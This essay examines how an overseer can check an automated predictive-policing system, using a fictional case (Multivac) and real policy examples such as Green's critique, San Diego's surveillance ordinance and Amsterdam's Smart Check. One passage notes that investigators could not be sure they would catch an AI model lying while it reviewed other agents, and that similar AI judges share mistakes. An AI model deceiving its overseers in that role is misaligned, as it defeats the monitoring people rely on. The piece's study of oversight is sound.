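Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the number of faulty entries that get past both checkers. An overseer who assumed independence would believe that 15 were left.

The overseer can estimate the correlation between two checkers' misses by giving both the same 200 known mistakes. If each misses 20, independent checkers would have about two misses in common. If they have 15 in common, the correlation is about 0.7, and the overseer should look for a different second checker.

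In Carro and colleagues' experiments, adding judges helped people more than it helped AI systems. A weighted vote among several people raised their accuracy from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. None of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even with larger groups, possibly because similar models make similar mistakes. Discussion among similar judges could do harm, because a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. In more varied groups, the pattern was reversed.

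In METR's investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and about 5 percent of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. The investigators did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Using models from different companies may reduce the correlation, but companies can train their models on much of the same text. Giving the checkers different information and tasks may help more. For Reed's entry, one checker could compare her birth date with a public register while the other asked her bank about the debts. A single corrupted file would then be less likely to mislead both.

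### When is checking cheaper than doing the work?

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues that human review cannot work for many of the tasks that police forces want to give to general-purpose AI. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

Relins and Birks contrast AI systems that write analyses with narrow systems that produce a score. An officer with a risk score does not have to repeat the calculation. He knows how accurate the system has been in tests, adds information it lacks, and decides what to do. But an AI system that reads a case file and writes an analysis has done the officer's own work. To find a mistake in the analysis, he must either already know the correct one, in which case he didn't need the system, or work it out himself, which saves no time. Relins and Birks conclude that police forces cannot have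 both the full savings and meaningful oversight. They recommend pausing the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for particular police tasks.

An officer can confirm a statement such as "nothing else in this file matters" only by reading the whole file. To check an overall judgment that a man poses a moderate risk, the officer has to weigh all the evidence again, and a well-written analysis might make the officer less inclined to do so.

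However, some results are hard to find but easy to check. An AI system might read 2,000 pages and report that a witness gave two dates for the same event, with a link to each. An officer can compare the two pages in a minute. He still doesn't know whether the system missed something else, but he has learned something useful without reading the other 1,998 pages.

The same applies to a long list of predictions. Suppose an AI checker marks 300 of Gulliman's 75,000 entries as faulty and passes the rest. At five minutes each, people can check the 300 in 25 hours. In another 25 hours, they can check a random sample of 300 from the rest. If they find no errors in the sample, they can rule out an error rate above about 1 percent among the entries the checker passed. This takes 50 hours instead of the 6,250 needed to check every entry, although the entries that could lead to an arrest would still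 need a full check.

Even a finding that links to its source can take time to check. METR's investigators had the passages the AI picked out, but often could not interpret them without reading much more of the surrounding text. Relins and Birks are therefore right that AI often saves less time than it seems to, but they consider only trusting the machine or repeating its work, and leave out quicker checks such as reading the linked passages.

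### Proofs and predictions

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, especially in mathematics. Finding two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they work. Similarly, if a long proof is written in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant can check that each step follows from the rules. This works whether the author is a person or a language model, and even if the author is dishonest.

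People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a program can verify a correct proof of the wrong theorem. They also have to get the proof into a formal language. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models. Many came with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, but the company warned that the manuscripts without them could contain errors.

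No proof assistant could verify that Clara Reed has a 14 percent chance of committing fraud. The prediction depends on how people like her have behaved and whether they will keep behaving that way, and neither follows from a set of rules.

Software can still verify parts of the report. It can confirm that the report includes every logged entry, that a birth date matches the public register, and that the system calculated a probability correctly from its data. These checks give people more time to examine other things, such as whether the data describe the right person.

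## What powers and organisation does the overseer need?

Many governments let agencies use algorithms for serious decisions as long as a person oversees each decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require or recommend such oversight and finds two flaws in them.

The first problem is that people can't reliably do what the policies require. Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone sign the decision. Others require meaningful oversight, which includes understanding the algorithm and considering all the relevant information. In the experiments Green cites, explanations did not help people use predictions better, and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit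 instructions to verify the output. People who overruled an algorithm tended to make the results worse.

The other flaw is that the promise of a human check makes a bad system easier to adopt. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that risk scores might be inaccurate and biased, but let judges consider them as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. Green objects that scores cannot improve sentences without changing some of them. If the court did not trust the scores, it should have kept them away from judges. A human check also shifts blame from the people who adopt a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong face-recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, although his department had chosen to use the software and he had admitted that it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

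Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction. His evidence is therefore about overseeing individual predictions, and does not show that overseeing a whole system is impossible. He proposes a kind of system-level oversight that begins before an agency uses the system.

### Approval before use

Green calls his alternative *institutional oversight*. In the first stage, the agency must write a report that justifies the system and shows that its use does not cross a "red line". Gulliman's Board would fail at this stage, because Green thinks governments should ban predictive policing however accurate it is.

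For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm has proved in tests. If the decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm is reliable, the agency may largely leave the decision to the algorithm. If the decision needs discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In the remaining cases, people should decide without the algorithm unless experiments show that it improves their decisions. Researchers would run these experiments first with laypeople and then with the staff who will do the work. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring the staff afterwards.

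Such an experiment could have helped Othman. Before an arrest depended on the filing rule, researchers could have tested whether his staff remembered it by giving them 50 old entries, ten of which really concerned a child listed in a parent's file.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

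Amsterdam did something similar with Smart Check, an algorithm that marked which welfare applications were worth investigating. Citizens took part in its development. According to the City of Amsterdam, it used 15 data points, and an employee checked each result during a pilot from April to July 2023. An account of a press investigation published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund says the city had followed recommended practice and spent heavily, but found in the pilot that the system was still not fair and effective. According to openresearch.amsterdam, council members asked for a technical session on the results and then agreed to stop the project. A pilot can also harm people, since some of the evidence came from real applicants, but this one involved far fewer of them than full use would have.

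### Cost, delay and systems that change

San Diego shows how hard it is to oversee surveillance technology across a whole city. In 2016 it installed streetlights with cameras, which the police used for investigations without the public's knowledge. After protests, the council passed an ordinance in 2022 that covers all the city's surveillance technology. For each item, a department must write a use policy and an impact report, hold community meetings, consult a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board and get the council's approval. It must then report every year on how it uses the technology and summarise the complaints.

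The cost of oversight looked manageable in San Diego. *Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022), by the San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst, estimated that the two departments with the most technologies might each ask for one or two more employees, at $100,000 to $150,000 per employee. The office could not estimate the cost of lawsuits or outside consultants.

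Delay was a bigger problem. The city had more than 300 technologies to review in a year, or almost six a week. According to the City of San Diego's *Why City's Privacy Ordinance Needs Revisions*, each review takes about six months and includes nine community meetings. La Jolla Light's *San Diego extends its deadline to review more than 300 surveillance technologies* (2023) reported that none had completed the process by July 2023, when the council extended the deadline by three years.

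In January 2024 San Diego's council exempted police databases from its surveillance transparency law, and also exempted software the police use to analyse data from approved or exempt sources (KPBS, *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law*, 2024). The burglary town's system might qualify for the exemption, since it analyses existing records. Part of the difficulty with the law was that its original definition covered tools as harmless as Google Maps. A city could save time by reviewing only systems whose output can lead to action against a person.

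Council members can also have too much to read. When Austin, Texas, voted in February 2026 to create a similar process, one member complained that colleagues had been given about three days to understand a 17-page policy, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act to create framework* (2026). A council that must judge hundreds of systems may approve them unread, much as Cigna's doctors allegedly signed denials.

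Approval can give the same false sense of security that Green finds in human oversight. In ABC 10News' *San Diego Police Chief Wahl defends license plate camera readers*, police chief Scott Wahl answers critics of the city's licence plate readers by citing the council's ordinance and the advisory board as safeguards. The board had advised the city against the cameras.

Another objection is that the system may change after it is approved. Abramsky (2026) reports in *San Diego's AI Battlefield Heats Up* that many contracts for plate readers and smart cameras let the supplier update the software without asking the local authority. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* partly addresses this problem. It requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before they use an automated decision system, and to update it when the system's function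 or scope changes. But a crime prediction system that retrains every month could start naming different people without any change in its function or scope. To detect this, an agency could run each new version on the same 1,000 old files and require a new review if more than, say, 20 of the results changed.

### The power to stop or narrow a system

San Diego's council can withdraw its approval at the annual review. In November 2026 it did so for the plate readers, which record passing cars so that police can look up where a car has been. The police said the cameras had helped to solve 941 cases since 2023. But a journalist had revealed that internal investigators used them to track an officer and a domestic violence victim he was suspected of having a relationship with. She was not suspected of any crime. According to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras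 remain* (2026), a council member asked why nobody had told the council that the police could track such people, and Wahl said he did not know. The police deny any misuse.

The council voted unanimously to remove the cameras, only five months after a majority had voted to keep the contract. The mayor could have vetoed a decision by five members, so a sixth member's change of mind was decisive, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*. The cameras will stay up until the city and the supplier agree on their removal. An agency that wants to be able to stop a system should settle in its contract how the supplier will switch it off and who will pay.

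Bodies that can only advise are easier to ignore. The Dutch government introduced SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, despite major objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State. Activists had to go to court to get it banned (Vervloesem, 2020, *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*).

Gulliman believes that switching off Multivac would bring down the government, so he needs the power to narrow what it does. San Diego's council withdrew approval for the plate readers but continued its approval of dozens of other police technologies the same night. Similarly, Gulliman could suspend arrests for fraud while his staff checked the files, and let action on other crimes continue. He could also have one district work without the list for a week to find out whether the police there still know how.

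### Thresholds, records and independent staff

An overseer who can set the threshold for action controls how many people the police disturb and how much work the checkers have. Colorado's Secretary of State has a similar power over election audits and has used it to tighten the risk limit.

Problems can arise when the people who use a system also set its threshold. In 2024, tests showed that the software British police use to search a national database of faces produced more wrong matches for women and Black people. Police chiefs raised the threshold for a match, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. A higher threshold always means losing some leads, and the forces may have had a good argument. But the people who might be wrongly matched had no say, so an official outside the police would have been better placed to decide.

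An overseer also needs records that staff have not filtered, so that he can check what they tell him. In the United States, inspectors general have a legal right to their agencies' records. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on 29 FBI applications to put people under secret surveillance. The FBI is supposed to keep a file for each application with evidence for every factual claim. It could not find the files for four of the 29, and the auditors found apparent errors or unsupported claims in each of the other 25. The department later concluded that very few of the errors were material. But a judge who read only the applications could not have known how poorly some of them matched their files.

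As well as access, an overseer needs staff to do the checking, and those staff should not depend on the people they check. In 2015, undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reportedly carried banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screening agency's acting head was replaced after the results leaked.

San Diego's police audited their own searches every week. They apparently saw nothing improper to report in the case of the tracked officer, because they thought the search was allowed. An outside auditor might have asked whether the council had agreed to such searches. The police chief also says his auditors noticed within two weeks that a setting allowed other agencies to use the data, but KPBS's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (2026) reported that out-of-state and federal agencies had access for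 months. If both accounts describe the same lapse, someone outside the police needs to find out which is right.

Gulliman therefore needs a few auditors whom he appoints and whose careers Othman cannot affect. They would receive Multivac's log directly and could visit district offices without notice. But Gulliman might also be able to remove them, just as President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. If their findings might embarrass him too, the auditors should be able to send them to someone else, such as a legislature.

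### Reporting serious entries upward

Othman and Leemy chose when to tell Gulliman about the threat to Multivac. A rule could have removed that choice. American nuclear plants must notify the regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency, and they define in advance which conditions, such as particular instrument readings, count as one. An operator therefore has to report an emergency even when hoping to fix the problem quietly. The regulator publishes the notices.

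The Board could require staff to inform the chairman at once of any entry that

- threatens Multivac or the government,
- has led to an arrest before any crime, or
- has become more probable after officers acted on it.

None of these conditions requires a high probability, so the first would have applied to the Manners entry at 12.3 percent. The list has to stay short. If 1 percent of the 75,000 entries met a condition, Gulliman would receive 750 urgent calls a day and would soon stop answering them.

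Staff will follow such a rule more readily if they don't risk punishment by doing so. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States can report their own mistakes to a scheme run by NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes their names from the reports, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintended violation reported within ten days. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. It receives tens of thousands of reports a year.

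The Board would need similar protection. Nobody should lose their job over an honest report that turns out to be unnecessary, and hiding a reportable entry should be a serious offence. Leemy should be able to report directly to Gulliman's auditors, because his superior, Othman, wants to wait. Gulliman would also have to withdraw his threat to punish Othman.

That would not remove Othman's main reason for silence, which was his belief that Gulliman would interfere and make things worse. The rule could therefore let Othman keep running the operation after informing Gulliman, unless Gulliman overruled him in writing. Having to write the order would make a panicked one less likely and leave a record of who gave it. In Gaube and colleagues' example of software that reads brain scans, front-line doctors can reach a senior radiologist, and a separate safety officer watches for gradual changes in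 the software. The Board would likewise benefit from a second person who hears about problems and is not busy dealing with them.

### What affected people know

Joseph Manners begged the arresting officer to tell him what he was accused of, but the officer refused. His wife remembered officials behaving differently when she was a girl. They telephoned a bank employee who was thinking of stealing $50,000 and told him not to, and he left the money alone.

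Manners knew that his file described Ben as well as himself, because fathers report their children's data to Multivac. He might still have missed the connection, as Othman did despite knowing the filing rule. But if the officer had told him that someone in his file was expected to destroy Multivac, he would have had a strong reason to think about who else was in it.

Ben's question to the complaints department in Baltimore eventually revealed what was happening. The department kept a record of the answer, but Multivac handles the questions itself, and no official looked at this one until officers traced Ben to the station an hour after he had left. An agency should send complaints about a system to a person who can see the evidence and suspend the action.

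In San Diego, lawsuits provided information that police statistics did not. Two men say a plate reader search led to their wrongful arrest, and another says police shot him after a misidentification. The courts have not established whether these claims are true, but KPBS listed the cases among the reasons opinion on the council changed.

Appeals are better for finding particular faults than for measuring how common faults are. Suppose officers detain 1,000 people, 100 of them because of a mistake. If 5 percent of the wrongly detained people appeal and 1 percent of the others do, there will be 5 justified appeals and 9 unjustified ones. Even if the Board decides every appeal correctly, its figures can mislead in both directions:

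| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 5 of 14, or 36 percent |
| Successful appeals as a share of detentions | 5 of 1,000, or 0.5 percent |
| Actual share of mistaken detentions | 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent |

Suppose the Board starts telling people what they are accused of and how to contest it, and 40 percent of those wrongly detained appeal. The number of successful appeals rises from 5 to 40, even though officers make no more mistakes than before. An official judged by that number has a reason to keep appeals difficult.

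People who never appeal may have had no real chance to. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. Many missed the deadline to appeal because the agency had sent notices to online accounts they no longer used. The state later reviewed about 22,000 accusations made without human involvement and found 93 percent of them wrong. An agency can look for such a problem much earlier by examining a random sample of cases that nobody appealed.

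### A six-hour day for Gulliman

With these powers and a small staff, Gulliman could spend his day like this:

| Minutes | Work | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | The 12 gravest entries | An emergency or an unjustified arrest |
| 150 | 30 entries picked at random | Mistakes that are common in the report |
| 60 | Unlisted cases and complaints | Missing entries, and mistakes that victims noticed |
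| 30 | Records of outcomes | Probabilities that are too high or too low |
| 60 | Questioning staff | Doubts and problems that are not in the records |

The overseer would check 42 entries at five minutes each, fewer than the 72 he could check if he did nothing else, but he would learn more about the system.

One of Gulliman's auditors would pick the 12 gravest entries from Multivac's full log, judging by the harm of the crime and the action officers plan to take. Other staff would have to check the remaining grave entries. Gulliman would roll dice to choose his 30 random entries each day. If he checked 300 entries over ten days and found no mistakes, he could rule out an error rate above about 1 percent. If 2 percent of entries were faulty and he noticed four out of five mistakes, he would find about five among the 300. A sudden fault affecting a fifth of the report would probably show up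 on the first day, because about six of his 30 entries would be faulty. But he might need months to be sure that the error rate had risen from 2 to 3 percent.

The overseer could review six unlisted cases and six complaints in the hour set aside for them. The unlisted cases would include people from a birth register and anyone whose arrest did not match an entry in the report. A computer would find these mismatches beforehand. His auditors would prepare the outcome records from hospital and court data, and he could study one kind of crime a day.

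He could then question four people, chosen partly at random from the district offices as well as headquarters, for 15 minutes each. He might ask which entry they trusted least and what they had decided not to report, then compare their answers with the log. Othman is practised at half-truths, but the officer outside the Manners house could have told the overseer that nobody had given orders about the rest of the family. One of the four could be another checker, since overseers in workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted to exchange views with others doing the same work.

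This schedule would probably not have saved Clara Reed from her night in a cell. Her entry was not among the 12 gravest, and it had a 1 in 2,500 chance of being in the day's random sample. If she complained the next morning, Gulliman could have her file corrected and look for other people whose debts had been mixed up.

Whether Gulliman would find the withheld Manners entry depends on who chooses the 12 gravest entries, and from which list. If Othman's office chose them, it would leave the entry out again, and a random sample of the edited list would miss it too. If an auditor chose them from the full log, the entry would be at or near the top on the first morning. If Multivac had not logged the entry, Gulliman might still learn of the case from the mismatched arrest or a complaint by Mrs Manners, but only after officers had acted.

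Gulliman might have found the entry without understanding it. With four weeks' experience and five minutes to read it, he would probably have seen a mild man with an alarming probability and agreed to watch him. He would have done better with a checklist that included finding out who else the file covered.

The schedule is also too slow for some emergencies. Ben got from the complaints booth to the inside of Multivac in a couple of hours, and a chairman who looks at the most serious entries once each morning could easily miss an emergency that develops that quickly. He would have to rely on staff to call him at once.
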